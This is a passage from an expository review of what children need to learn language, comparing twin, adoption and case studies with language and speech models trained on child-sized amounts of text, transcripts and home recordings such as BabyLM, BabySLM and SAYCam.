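Dale and colleagues suspect that genes passed from parent to child matter more than children prompting their parents to talk. A twin study is poorly suited to confirming this. A parent's genes affect how that parent talks to both twins, whether the twins are identical or fraternal, so they cannot explain why parents treat identical twins more alike. The 40% therefore probably reflects children prompting talk and misses some of the genetic overlap with parents. Parents also supplied the answers about their own talk and most of the answers about their children's language, which is a simpler reason for caution.

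Other evidence suggests that talk has some effect of its own. In the twin sample, parents' talk at age three predicted the children's language at four, after allowing for their language at three, with a correlation of 0.13. The reverse prediction, from early language to later parental talk, was 0.07. Both correlations are small, and influence seems to run in both directions. Adoption removes the genetic link between parent and child, and Dale and colleagues cite an adoption study which concluded that mothers' responsiveness to infants' vocalisations had an environmental effect. Coffey and Snedeker add that most of the few studies free of genetic confounding still find a link, and that children's language often improves in randomised trials that get parents to talk more. More talk therefore probably speeds up learning, but by less than the raw correlation suggests.

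### What children can do without

Talk may still be necessary for language learning despite the weak correlation. Almost every child in these studies had conversation every day, and something that every child has enough of cannot explain the differences between them. Coffey and Snedeker also had no data from rural, non-Western communities, where input is lowest. Children with unusual input provide better evidence of whether talk is necessary, though the correlations are more useful for finding out what helps.

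| Ingredient | What happened without it, or with little | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Language the child can perceive | Deaf children without sign learned almost no English and invented gestures | Necessary for learning a community's language |
| Conversation in some language | A boy with television and a little nursery school spoke late and built odd sentences | Probably necessary for normal progress, on the evidence of one family |
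| Frequent speech addressed to the child | Tseltal children reached milestones at about the usual ages | Helpful for vocabulary, and partly replaceable by overhearing |
| Speaking | Children who could not speak still learned to understand grammar | Replaceable for understanding, but needed for practising speech |
| Sight | Blind people knew most of what sighted people know about how animals look | Largely replaceable, except for some facts about colour |

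The replacements all came from a world the children shared with other people. Tseltal infants could watch the conversations they overheard, Kelli could feel the table, and Lenneberg's boy could answer by moving his head. None of these children learned from language alone, so their cases don't show whether enough language could replace all the other ingredients at once.

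## Text models trained on child-sized amounts of language

Every child in those case studies shared a world with other people, but researchers can give a computer words alone. They take a language model with random parameters, train it on roughly as many words as a child hears, and test what it has learned about grammar, word meaning and the world. A model trained on transcripts of family conversations gets what people said around children, but not the voices, the toys or the chance to answer.

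### Fixing the learner and changing its text

Researchers call the usual method controlled rearing, after experiments that raise animals in controlled surroundings. They train models with the same design, size and training procedure, changing only the text. If one model does better on a test, the text must be the reason. Nobody could do this with children, who differ in their genes and homes as well as in what they hear.

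The comparison is fair only if the texts are the same length, because more text usually helps. A model's random starting values alone can also move its score by several points, so researchers train several copies on each text and check whether scores differ more between texts than between copies trained on the same text.

Before a language model is trained, software scans a body of text and chooses which words and pieces of words will be its tokens, so the model starts with a list of units that a child would have to discover. Feng and colleagues made one list from the talk of all the families in their study, because many families used too few different words to make their own. A model trained on one family's talk therefore started with a list based partly on other families' talk.

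### How far small models get

The best-known work of this kind is the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. At Frank's average rate of 561,000 words a month, a child would take about a year and a half to hear 10 million words and about 15 years to hear 100 million.

The BabyLM Challenge organisers supply a text collection, though entrants may use their own. The 100-million-word version contains 29 million words from CHILDES, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia and 9 million from adult conversations (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

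The best BLiMP scores that Bazin and colleagues found were 81% with 10 million words of training text and 86% with 100 million. Both came from GPT-BERT, a 2024 design that learns partly by predicting the next word and partly by filling in hidden ones. Ten times as much text added only five points, so most of what these models learned about BLiMP's grammar came from the first 10 million words. A single person agrees with the test's answers on close to 90% of the sentence pairs, and a group's majority vote agrees on 96%.

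The model's design matters at least as much. In 2025 the organisers trained GPT-BERT and the plainer GPT-2 on the same 100 million words, with the same number of passes. GPT-BERT averaged up to 63.0 on the language tasks, compared with 55.4 for GPT-2. None of the new entries that Charpentier and colleagues list for that track beat GPT-BERT's best overall average. In the 10-million-word track, however, two entries reached 42.3, compared with 37.4 for the best older design. Most of the gains came from new designs and training objectives. The most popular idea, and the one closest to a child's experience, was to order the text from simple to complex, but Bazin and colleagues report that ordering text by hand has not consistently helped.

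The organisers also scored how closely each model resembled people, for example whether people took longer to read words to which the model gave a low probability, and whether it learned words in the order children do. In the 10-million-word track, the model with the highest score on language tasks, 58.3, scored only 8.4 on resemblance. The model that resembled people most, at 31.5, scored 53.2 on the language tasks. A high score on language tasks is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model of a child.

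Small models also fail at some things entirely. The organisers tried replacing part of the testing with plain instructions, but models of this size could not reliably pick up a task that way. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for learning from examples in a prompt appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In a test where models had to form the past tense of invented verbs, performance did not change for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to improve.

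BLiMP's average score also hides how well models handle the constructions that linguists argue about most. To turn *the dog that is barking is hungry* into a question, English speakers move the second *is* to the front and ask *is the dog that is barking hungry?* A learner who thought the first *is* moves would ask *is the dog that barking is hungry?* In his poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, Noam Chomsky claimed that children hear too little evidence to choose the right rules by statistics alone, so they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be.

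Small models have done badly on these cases. Bazin and colleagues describe a 2026 test set built around them. GPT-2 scored 65% on it after training on 10 million words, and even with 50 million it barely beat chance on question formation. In a 2023 study, models trained only on CHILDES preferred a rule based on word order to one based on sentence structure. BabyLM results therefore do not refute Chomsky's argument, although some psycholinguists and philosophers have claimed they do. Bazin and colleagues add that the results do not prove that innate grammar is necessary either.

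*BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2026 rules, which keep both word limits and the ceiling of about ten passes over the text that the organisers introduced in 2025. In 2024, models that repeated the text more often had scored higher, and Choshen and colleagues object that children "do not experience repeated exposure to their input". Even with ten passes, a model trained on 100 million words processes a billion words, which a child would need almost 150 years to hear.

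Models that learn from images or from another model's feedback now compete in the main tracks. A new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese, with a combined limit of 100 million words. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the general 100-million-word track was 80.75% as of 6 May 2026.

### Models trained on one family's talk

BabyLM mixes many sources, so it cannot show how one child's input differs from another's. Feng and colleagues trained models on the speech of individual families, using videos from BabyView, a collection filmed at home from the child's viewpoint. Speech-recognition software transcribed the videos. They used 20 English-speaking families, whose transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to 725,600 tokens.

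They trained one model on each family, four on mixtures of 2, 5, 10 or 20 families cut to the size of the largest family, and one on all the data. They did this for two sizes each of GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, with five random starts each time. One test was Zorro, and another checked whether people also judge the words the model treats as similar to be similar. A property inheritance test checked whether a model given text saying that an invented creature is a kind of bird would attribute a bird's features to it. A world knowledge test checked whether the model could identify which of two outcomes is plausible in a given situation. The table shows the results for GPT-2 small.

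| Training text | Tokens | Zorro | Word similarity (correlation with people) | Property inheritance | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 | 142,000 | 55% | 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| Largest single family | 726,000 | 58% | 0.04 | 50% | 50% |
| Mixture of 20 families | 734,000 | 57% | 0.04 | 50% | 50% |
| All the talk of all 20 families | 2.8 million | 67% | 0.15 | 51% | 50% |

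Guessing gives 50% on every test except word similarity, where it gives 0. With more text, grammar scores improved, word similarity scores rose slightly from near zero, and the other two scores stayed at chance. The other three models showed the same pattern, with Zorro scores of 63% to 67% on the full collection.

If a token is between half a word and a word, the average family's transcript contains only four to eight days' worth of the words an average child hears, and the whole collection contains two and a half to five months' worth. GPT-2 small was trained for up to 20 passes over it. A score of 67% is respectable for a few months' worth of words, but it doesn't measure what the 20 children had learned, because the cameras recorded only a small part of what each child heard.

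Scores in the high fifties are very weak evidence that a model has learned grammar. The larger GPT-BERT model scored 62% after training on a family with only 3,457 tokens, and no other family gave it a higher score. It scored 59% after training on the family with 725,600 tokens. Since 3,457 tokens are too few to learn English grammar from, a model can probably score several points above chance by using something cruder, such as a preference for common words.

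Mixing families made no clear difference either. With the amount of text held constant, GPT-2 small scored 60% when trained on a mixture of two families and 57% on a mixture of 20. Copies of the model trained on the same text differed from each other by about as much.

To see what happens with more text, Feng and colleagues trained the same models on TinyDialogues, a collection of short conversations between children and adults written by GPT-4. With 10 to 200 million tokens, scores rose on all four tests, including world knowledge. The researchers suggest that the synthetic conversations are richer and more varied than real family talk. This is likely, but the family transcripts stopped at 2.8 million tokens and the synthetic ones started at 10 million, so the two were never compared at the same size. GPT-4 was also trained on an enormous amount of text before it wrote the dialogues, and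 a model trained on TinyDialogues indirectly learns some of what GPT-4 learned from that text. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) criticizes this kind of material in its title.

### Which families' talk worked best

Families with similar amounts of talk produced models whose scores differed by several points. To find out why, Feng and colleagues measured 175 features of each text and used three statistical methods to see which features went with the models' scores. These were among the ones that came up most often:

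- how strongly neighbouring words go together, as in set phrases
- how much the caregiver said, and how much the child said
- how often a caregiver's utterance followed a child's
- how varied the sequences of word classes were, such as a noun after a verb
- how far the text differed from the other texts

Feng and colleagues describe this combination as broadly consistent with what makes good input for children. But the list may mostly show again that more text helps, because several of these features are counts, and a family that records for longer has higher counts of all of them, including caregivers' replies. Finding replies on the list may therefore not be evidence that conversation itself matters.

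There were also far more features than texts, 175 against 25, and five of the 25 texts were made from the other 20, so some features will fit by accident. A fair check is to predict the scores of texts that the statistical method has not seen. On this check, one method explained 66% of the variation in Zorro scores for the smaller GPT-2 and 29% for the larger. For both GPT-BERT models, it predicted worse than assuming that every text gets the average score. The features could not predict property inheritance scores for any model, which is unsurprising because every score was about 50%.

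The families also filled in the CDI every few months, so Feng and colleagues could estimate the age at which children learned each word and test whether the models' predictions explained these ages better than word frequency did. The predictions were related to the ages, but word frequency explained the ages as well or better, even when the model was trained on 24.5 million words of CHILDES.

### Whether speech to children is better training text

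If caregivers adjust their speech to suit a learner, that speech might also suit a language model. Philip Huebner and colleagues (2021) provided the best early support for this idea with BabyBERTa, a small model trained on 5 million tokens of child-directed speech. It scored about as well on grammar as a much larger model trained on 30 billion tokens of text for adults, and it scored higher on the Zorro grammar test than an identical model trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text.

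Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) found in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* that models trained only on child-directed speech did worse on Zorro and on word similarity than models trained on more varied text, such as Wikipedia or the BabyLM mixture. The gap on Zorro was apparently slight, judging from the summary in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025). Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their study gave no evidence of what caused the gap.

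Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison in English, French and German. They used only what adults said to children, 2.3 to 4.3 million words per language, and matched it with the same amount of Wikipedia text. English sentences averaged 6 words in the speech to children and 25 words in Wikipedia.

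Whether child-directed speech or Wikipedia was the better training text depended on the test. In English, a next-word model scored 61% on BLiMP with either text, but on Zorro it scored higher with child-directed speech (76% to 69%). On CLAMS, which covers only subject-verb agreement (*the pilot smiles* against *the pilot smile*), training on Wikipedia gave clearly higher scores in English (71% to 60%), French (80% to 64%) and German (81% to 69%).

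The model trained on speech to children owed part of its advantage on Zorro to questions. About 40% of English utterances to children are questions, and Zorro includes pairs that test question forms. The model's training data therefore contained far more examples of those forms than an encyclopedia does.

Word frequency can bias a test in the same way. A model trained on text that contains *daddy* 7,028 times and *president* 49 times will probably do better on sentences with *daddy*, regardless of what it knows about grammar. Padovani and colleagues therefore built two new sets of agreement pairs, one with typical CHILDES words and one with typical Wikipedia words, each ranging from common to rare. They also kept the verb fixed and changed only the noun, so a model had to assign *walks* a higher probability after *the boy* than after *the boys*. The Wikipedia models still scored higher in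 all three languages and on both sets of words. In English, they scored 72% on the CHILDES words and 75% on the Wikipedia words, while the models trained on speech to children scored 63% on each.

This is good evidence that child-directed speech is a worse source for subject-verb agreement, but agreement is a small part of grammar. Encyclopedias are full of third-person statements, which is where English marks agreement, while parents often talk about *you* and *I*. Padovani and colleagues also note that caregivers often leave the ending off a verb when talking to children, which could teach a model the wrong pattern. They also suggest that because speech to children is repetitive, a model can rely on memorised phrases, while more varied text forces it to generalise. In line with this, the models that scored worse tended to depend more on word frequency, but the correlation was weak (−0.34)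 and could easily be chance.

*Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (Binyamin and Sulem, 2026) compared models trained on child-directed speech with models trained on Wikipedia, in English and French. Training on 2.5 million tokens of child-directed speech made models better at judging grammar when they learned a single language, while training on Wikipedia made them consistently better at tasks about meaning. The pattern held for three model designs. Padovani and colleagues had found that models trained on Wikipedia did better in French, but they tested French only on agreement, which may explain the conflicting results.

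### Finishing sentences instead of judging them

In all these grammar tests, a model chooses between two finished sentences, but a toddler has to produce speech. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, trained identical models on five texts of 10 million words each and gave them sentence beginnings to complete, such as *I like to play with my*.

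The idea of training a model on text full of repeated sentence patterns comes from research on constructions. Much of what parents say starts with one of a small number of familiar openings, such as *it's* or *what is*, followed by a slot that many words can fill, like the X in *X gone*. In one study of mothers' speech, more than 65% of utterances began this way. If children learn to talk by filling such slots, a text full of them should help a model produce sentences early.

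Bunzeck and Zarrieß used 50 common sentence openings from children's own speech and 50 from educational web pages, leaving out any that were frequent in the training text. Another language model, which they had checked against expert judgements, classified each completed sentence as acceptable or unacceptable. The table shows these results beside those from the usual tests. MultiBLiMP's agreement pairs come from real texts.

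| Training text | Acceptable, children's openings | Acceptable, web openings | BLiMP | Zorro | MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children (CHILDES) | 93% | 44% | 64% | 74% | 59% |
| BabyLM mixture | 81% | 38% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Educational web pages | 44% | 21% | 68% | 77% | 91% |
| Educational web pages, sentences of up to six words | 60% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 53% |
| TinyDialogues | 91% | 62% | 61% | 69% | 57% |

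The model trained on ordinary web pages did best on two of the three judgment tests but worst at completing sentences, even when the openings came from web pages. After only a tenth of the training, the CHILDES model completed *I like to play with my* with *toys*, while the web model continued it with *be a few of the world*. The web model did not produce acceptable sentences until it had gone through all its training text once.

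Sentence length explains some of this gap. The CHILDES model wrote short sentences, and a five-word sentence has fewer places to go wrong than a 20-word one. The model trained on short web sentences is a rough control for length. It scored 60% on children's openings, above the 44% for ordinary web text but still far below 93%. On web openings, its score was too close to the CHILDES model's to tell which was better.

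Bunzeck and Zarrieß call the minimal-pair tests comprehension, but a model can prefer *the pilot smiles* to *the pilot smile* without knowing what a pilot is. The judge also saw each completion by itself, so an acceptable sentence might not suit a conversation. Still, the same training text looked poor when the model had to choose between sentences and excellent when it had to produce simple ones, and children have to produce simple sentences long before they master the finer points of agreement.

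The other disagreements have similar causes. Models do well on tests whose sentences resemble their training text, and researchers have chosen different tests, model designs and comparison texts. Wikipedia is an awkward comparison for child-directed speech because it is both written and meant for adults. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026), a study of how models learn verbs, separates these two differences by adding a third text of the same size, made from adult conversations.

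### Objections to transcripts as a stand-in for experience

Even a perfect test would not show whether the training text resembles the input a child gets. Transcripts omit the sound of speech and the scene around it. In a sample from BabyView, a mother says *Let's try to put it on*, and the text doesn't show what *it* refers to. Padovani and colleagues note that their set-up also lacks interaction, feedback, any pressure to communicate, and the limits of a child's memory. They propose testing child-directed speech in models that take part in exchanges, where it might help more than it does as text alone.

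Transcripts also have gaps. CHILDES transcribers write *xxx* for speech they cannot make out, and Bunzeck and Zarrieß's CHILDES model ranked *xxx* among its ten most likely words after *give me the*.

Bazin and colleagues argue that repetition gives the model a further advantage. In ten passes over the training text, it processes the same sentence containing a rare construction ten times. A child may remember an unusual sentence, but certainly not every sentence word for word.

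Researchers also disagree about whether to include what the children said in the training data. Padovani and colleagues removed it, but Feng and colleagues kept it, even though a model trained this way learns to predict immature sentences.

The most serious problem with BabyLM's scores is the adult prose in the training data. The 2024 winner was trained on a mixture in which only about 10% of the words were child-directed speech, and the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was trained on none. Even the official mixture has odd effects. After *give me the*, the model that Bunzeck and Zarrieß trained on it gave the highest probabilities to *money* and *gun*, apparently because the mixture includes film subtitles, while the model trained on CHILDES gave them to *one* and *car*. The organisers cleaned the collection before the 2026 round because models trained on it had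 produced hate speech.

Bazin and colleagues found no consistent relation between the share of transcribed speech in a corpus and a model's grammar score. They argue that a good model of a child should be sensitive to whether its input resembles a child's, so the lack of an effect suggests that models and infants learn differently. This is weak evidence for their conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. The studies they compared used different model designs as well as different texts, and they left out tests of production, where speech to children made a large difference. It is also uncertain how much child-directed speech matters to children, as the Tseltal infants show.

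### What success and failure show about children

The clearest success in this research is the 76% score on Zorro, because that model was trained only on what adults said to American children. Its 4.3 million words are fewer than an average child hears in eight months. The order of words in that speech therefore provides enough evidence for a learner with no built-in grammar to learn many of the distinctions in English grammar, at least if it can go over the text repeatedly. Lack of evidence is no longer a reason to think those distinctions must be innate. The low resemblance scores in BabyLM are a reason to doubt that children learn them the same way.

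A model's success after training on mixed text is weaker evidence of what children can learn from the language they hear. Bunzeck and Zarrieß cite a model trained on the BabyLM mixture that had learned which words fit the open slots of constructions as abstract as *let alone*. That is impressive for 100 million words or fewer, but the model may have learned it from Wikipedia, which toddlers don't read, or from the subtitles.

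Failures are harder to attribute to the text. GPT-2 scored more than seven points below GPT-BERT on the language tasks after training on identical words, so the words contained information that GPT-2 did not learn. A later design may also learn question formation from text, but at present children manage it and models trained on 50 million words do not. Bazin and colleagues cite research in which children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about that many words. Children may have a built-in bias that the models lack. They may also get help from outside the sentence, since a child who can see the barking dog and wants to know whether it is hungry already has some idea which *is* belongs to the question. Transcripts leave out the dog, the wish to know and the answer, so we cannot tell from a model's failure which of them mattered.

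The chance-level scores on world knowledge are the easiest to explain. People rarely tell toddlers that dropped cups fall, because toddlers learn this by dropping cups themselves.

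## Models trained on recordings of what children hear and see

Some researchers train models on recordings to restore what transcripts leave out. A model that starts from sound has to find the words in it, and a model that also gets video can link words to things. Both are closer to a child's situation in these respects than a text model is. But models that start from sound have learned much less than text models trained on transcripts of the same speech, except where researchers simplified the sound or used text.

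### Learning from raw sound

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second. Two recordings of the same word never contain exactly the same measurements. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) reviews models that learn from such recordings without labels. Many of these models combine two networks.

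The first network, the encoder, converts each 10- or 20-millisecond slice of sound into a list of numbers. In one widely used design, it learns by picking which of several short snippets came next in a recording. If the wrong snippets come from the same speaker at nearly the same time, voice and background noise don't help identify the right one, so the network does better by relying on speech sounds. A clustering program then sorts the lists into a fixed number of groups, often between 500 and about 2,000, and replaces each slice with its group number, so that a moment of speech becomes a string such as 17, 17, 203, 45.

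The second network is an ordinary language model that learns to predict the next number in the string, just as a text model predicts the next word.

Neither network gets a list of the language's sounds or words, so researchers test what each has learned. A sound test uses two recordings of *bat* and one of *bit*. The model scores a point if its numbers for the second *bat* are closer to those for the first *bat* than to those for *bit*. A word test pairs a real word with an invented one, such as *hello* and *lello*, and the model scores a point if it gives the real word a higher probability. Guessing would score 50% on both tests.

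Räsänen describes experiments that Marvin Lavechin and others published in 2025, in which a model of this kind learned from English or French audiobooks. It scored 75% on the sounds of its own language after 50 hours and 81% after 3,200 hours. It always did better on its own language than on the other, as older infants do. But its score on the foreign sounds also rose, whereas infants get worse at some foreign contrasts. Lavechin's team notes that infant researchers mostly test contrasts the native language lacks, while the model was tested on every contrast in the foreign language, so the results are hard to compare.

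The model did much worse on words. After 3,200 hours of audio, more than the average child hears in four years by Frank's estimate, it preferred the real word in only 63% of pairs. It did best on words that were frequent in its training data.

### Audiobooks and real homes

For BabySLM, Lavechin and colleagues used 128 hours of recordings of six American children talking and playing with their parents. This speech differs from an audiobook, in which one person reads clearly into a microphone. The researchers had the recordings as audio, written transcripts, and phonemes (the distinct speech sounds of a language), which software derived from the transcripts.

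A model trained on the phonemes preferred the real word in 75% of pairs, while a model trained on the sound did so in only 57%. The 57% may overstate the sound model's ability, because it scored 47% on a smaller set of pairs in two other voices. In the grammar test, the sound model scored at chance, while a model trained on the written words scored 65%.

The researchers then trained a model on 1,024 hours of adult speech from recorders that children in 61 American families wore in daily life. This was the most realistic input they used, but the model scored 50% on both tests, which is chance. A model of the same design trained on the same number of hours of audiobooks scored clearly above chance on words.

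Noise is only part of the problem, because the model also had to apply what it had learned from noisy recordings to test pairs of clear synthetic speech. Lavechin and colleagues consider this fair, since infants learn at home and then do well with clean recordings in a laboratory.

### Why speech is harder than text

A speech model has to learn from units that stand for sounds rather than words, from very long sequences, and from words that sound different each time someone says them. To separate these difficulties, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?*, trained models of one design on different forms of the same 50,000 hours of audiobooks. That is about 70 years of speech at the rate Frank's average child hears it. The table shows how often each model chose a word over a non-word, a grammatical sentence over an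 ungrammatical one, and a fitting continuation of a short story over an unrelated one.

| Form of the training data | Words | Grammar | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, in pieces of words | 85% | 75% | 74% |
| Phonemes, one symbol each | 86% | 75% | 67% |
| Phonemes, with symbols repeated for as long as the sound lasts | 86% | 66% | 58% |
| Units from an encoder | 51% | 57% | 53% |

Replacing text with phonemes did not change performance on words or grammar. Stretching the phonemes to their real duration, which made the strings about five times as long, lowered performance on grammar and the story test but not on words. Performance on words collapsed only with the encoder's units, which vary with the speaker and the manner of speaking. If the model never gets the same string for *camel* twice, it has little chance to learn that *camel* is a word, and grammar builds on words.

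The 51% that Wang's team got is lower than the 63% that Lavechin's team got from far less speech, but the scores are not directly comparable because Wang's team tested mostly rare words and the two teams used different encoders. Both teams found the word test difficult, and Wang's team attributed this mainly to the variability of speech.

More training helps, but slowly. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, trained more than 50 speech models of different sizes and compared them with text models. Over the range they studied, the score Q on a test grew with the amount of computing C spent on training, according to a power law:

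Q ∝ C^γ

The exponent γ sets how fast the score grows. For BLiMP, it was 0.066 for text models and 0.021 for speech models, which were tested on the sentences read aloud. Ten times as much computing multiplies a text model's score by 10^0.066, or 1.16. A speech model needs 10^(0.066/0.021), or about 1,400, times as much computing for the same gain. This is the basis for the conclusion that linguistic ability grows up to three orders of magnitude more slowly from speech than from text.

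The gap is smaller on two tests about stories, where the same calculation gives roughly 500 and 36 instead of 1,400. These figures refer to computation, which is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. Cuervo and Marxer found that it is best to increase both by the same factor, so 1,400 times the computation means about 37 times the speech, whereas a text model would need about three times the text. They consider their extrapolations optimistic because scores level off as they approach a ceiling.

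The study's best speech model scored 61% on spoken BLiMP, and the largest text model in the comparison scored 80%. The speech model was trained on 160,000 hours of audio, including stories read by a synthetic voice, which would take a child over 200 years to hear. By this standard, children learn from speech far better than the models do, and the gap is wider than one would estimate from the word counts for text models.

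### Speech models that borrow from text

Engineers have mostly got around the problem by training speech models on text as well. One method is to continue training a text model on sequences that alternate between text and sound units, sometimes within a single sentence. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, found that models trained this way improve faster than speech-only models as training computation increases. They recommend the method even to researchers interested only in speech, provided that the text model is good enough.

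*MiMo-Audio* (2025), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, is the largest effort on record. Its developers trained it on over 100 million hours of speech, which a child would need about 139,000 years to hear. The model can carry out new tasks, such as converting one voice into another, after a few examples. It also answers general-knowledge questions almost as well when a synthetic voice reads them as when they are written.

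But the developers started from Xiaomi's text model, and they trained the component that turns sound into units partly by having another network transcribe speech from those units. The result therefore does not show how much language a learner can acquire from speech alone.

Two experiments from 2026 measure how far models trained without text still fall short. In *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) trained three models on the same 10,000 hours of speech. The first used only the transcripts, the second used only the sound, and the third generated text slightly ahead of its speech. Each model was given the first three seconds of a recording, or the transcript of those seconds, and continued it. The researchers transcribed the spoken continuations and measured perplexity with a large text model. A perplexity of 30 means that,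 on average, the text model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. Lower perplexity usually means more coherent language.

On one set of test recordings, the text model's continuations had a perplexity of about 30, compared with 53 for the model with both streams and 187 for the speech-only model. Increasing the speech to 45,000 hours lowered the speech-only model's perplexity by less than a fifth. The speech-only model was almost as good as the model with both streams at producing natural sequences of phonemes, and it kept the speaker's voice better, but its continuations made much less sense. All three models had started from the same small text model, so a speech-only model with no earlier exposure to text would probably have done even worse.

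In the second experiment, reported in *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) gave models the beginnings of factual sentences and counted a success if any of five continuations contained the right answer. Two small text models succeeded on 78% and 87% of the sentences. MiMo-Audio, which generates its next words as text before speaking them, reached 49.5% when the sentences and answers were spoken. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 240,000 hours of speech, with no text during its speech training, reached 2.9%.

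That model also began as a text model, so it once had access to many of the facts, but training on speech did not teach it to say them. The exact gaps are unreliable because the models differ in size, data and design, and transcribing spoken names introduces errors, but a drop from about 80% to 3% is too large to explain that way. Text is a very useful shortcut for building a machine that talks, but it does not help explain how children learn language, because infants cannot read.

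### Eight children's first 1,000 days

Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, recorded individual children far more extensively than earlier researchers had. They ran cameras and microphones in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over the first 1,000 days of each child's life. So far they have modelled eight of the children, whose recordings cover between 495 and 990 days. Software detected and transcribed speech near the child, which gave 1,900 to 6,600 hours of audio and 6 to 27 million words per child. Parents filled in the CDI every month from when their child was eight months old.

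The researchers trained a separate model for each child, with the same design and no prior knowledge of English. An encoder sorts each 20-millisecond slice of sound into one of 512 units, and a second network predicts the next unit. Each model gets the speech in the order people said it, starting at a simulated age of two months. It gets two hours of speech a day at first and eight hours from 14 months. At the end of each simulated week, the researchers tested each model on the following week's speech.

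A phoneme counted as learned once at least 30% of its occurrences fell on units that stood for that phoneme at least half the time. By this measure the eight models learned between 36 and 38 of the 39 English phonemes, mostly in about 12 to 15 months. The first child's model missed one phoneme, the sound in the middle of *measure*, which was too rare in the recordings.

The researchers tested word learning by checking how confidently the second network predicted the units of a word as it unfolded. They counted a prediction as correct if confidence stayed high over at least 90% of the word's duration, and a word as learned after 15 correct predictions. They then compared the model's growing vocabulary with the words on the CDI that the child understood, at nine points from 10% to 90% of the list. The model reached these points an average of 22 days earlier or later than the child, and the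 averages for individual children ranged from 15 to 56 days. The age at which children knew half the list differed by up to ten months.

The models needed a great deal of speech. When Raviv and colleagues gave the first child's model only 70% of the daily speech, it learned about 90% as many CDI words by 24 months as it did with all of the speech. With 30%, about 2.6 hours a day, it learned 80 of the 649 words, and with 10% it learned none. They conclude that modelling a child requires extremely dense recordings.

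The same numbers suggest that the model is a less efficient learner than a child. People in these homes said around 3,500 words an hour, so 2.6 hours a day is about 9,000 words. Many children hear less than that and still learn to talk. This comparison is not conclusive, because a model tuned to a smaller amount of speech might do better than one that had most of its speech taken away.

### How much of the match is built in

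An average error of 22 days over the first two years is impressive, but several of the researchers' choices produced it or made the task easier.

Because the microphones were often far from the speaker, the researchers trained the models on synthesised speech instead of the recorded sound. A speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud in eight adult female voices, one of which resembled the child's mother and read 30% of the material. Even the words of fathers and brothers were read in female voices. The synthesis also removed the noise, echoes, overlapping talk and natural melody of speech, which are among the difficulties that left the BabySLM model at chance. The phoneme result therefore shows that a model can find the sounds of English in clearly pronounced speech containing about as many words as a child hears. It leaves open whether a model could find them in what the child actually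 heard.

The models also went over the speech many times. After each simulated day, a model processed that day's speech once and then sampled earlier speech, favouring recent days, until it had processed 25 to 40 times the day's amount. With only one to five passes, it learned hardly any words. Raviv and colleagues justify the replay with evidence that the brain reactivates memories during sleep. But 25 passes over eight hours of speech means processing 200 hours of accurately detailed speech a day. A sleeping infant's brain would have to replay speech much faster than it was spoken, or much more selectively. Even BabyLM's ten passes have drawn objections.

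The most important choice concerns timing. The researchers set three of each model's parameters by using the child's own vocabulary record:

- They adjusted how often the model updates itself so that the encoder would settle at about the age when the child understood 50 words.
- They scheduled the second network's learning to pick up at the age when the child knew about half the CDI list.
- They chose 25, 30, 35 or 40 passes depending on which gave the best match with the child's progress.

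Because the model's pace is set using two of the child's milestones, its timing can hardly be far off between them. The close match in timing therefore mostly shows that the model can be tuned to a child, and it gives little evidence that differences in what the children heard explain why some learned faster. The results that the researchers did not tune are more informative. The models only partly matched the steepness of the children's learning curves, because they started late and then caught up quickly. They learned nouns in much the same order as the children, though frequent words may simply come early for both. A convincing test would use the settings from seven children to predict the eighth child's progress from the recordings alone.

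The comparison data for children are also partly estimated. Parents' reports of which words a child understood stop at 16 months, so the researchers extended a fitted curve to estimate comprehension at later ages. For three children, the recorded speech ran out after 14 to 20 simulated months, so they extended the model's curve as well.

Finally, the two sides of the comparison measure different things. Parents marked a word if the child understood it, which usually means that the child responds sensibly to it. The model was credited with knowing *cup* if it could predict the rest of the word's sound from its beginning, even though it had no link between the word and actual cups. The scoring program also took the starting point of each word from the transcript, so the model did not have to work out where words begin. Learning a word's sound is part of learning the word, and infants do it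 before they know what most words mean. But the model's score for familiar sounds could match a child's count of understood words even if the model had learned nothing about meaning.

### Adding what the child sees

A model needs something besides sound to link words with things. The best-known attempt used SAYCam, a collection of videos from head-mounted cameras that three children wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake, 2024) used 61 hours of video from one of the children, Sam, which is as much time as the child spends awake in about five days.

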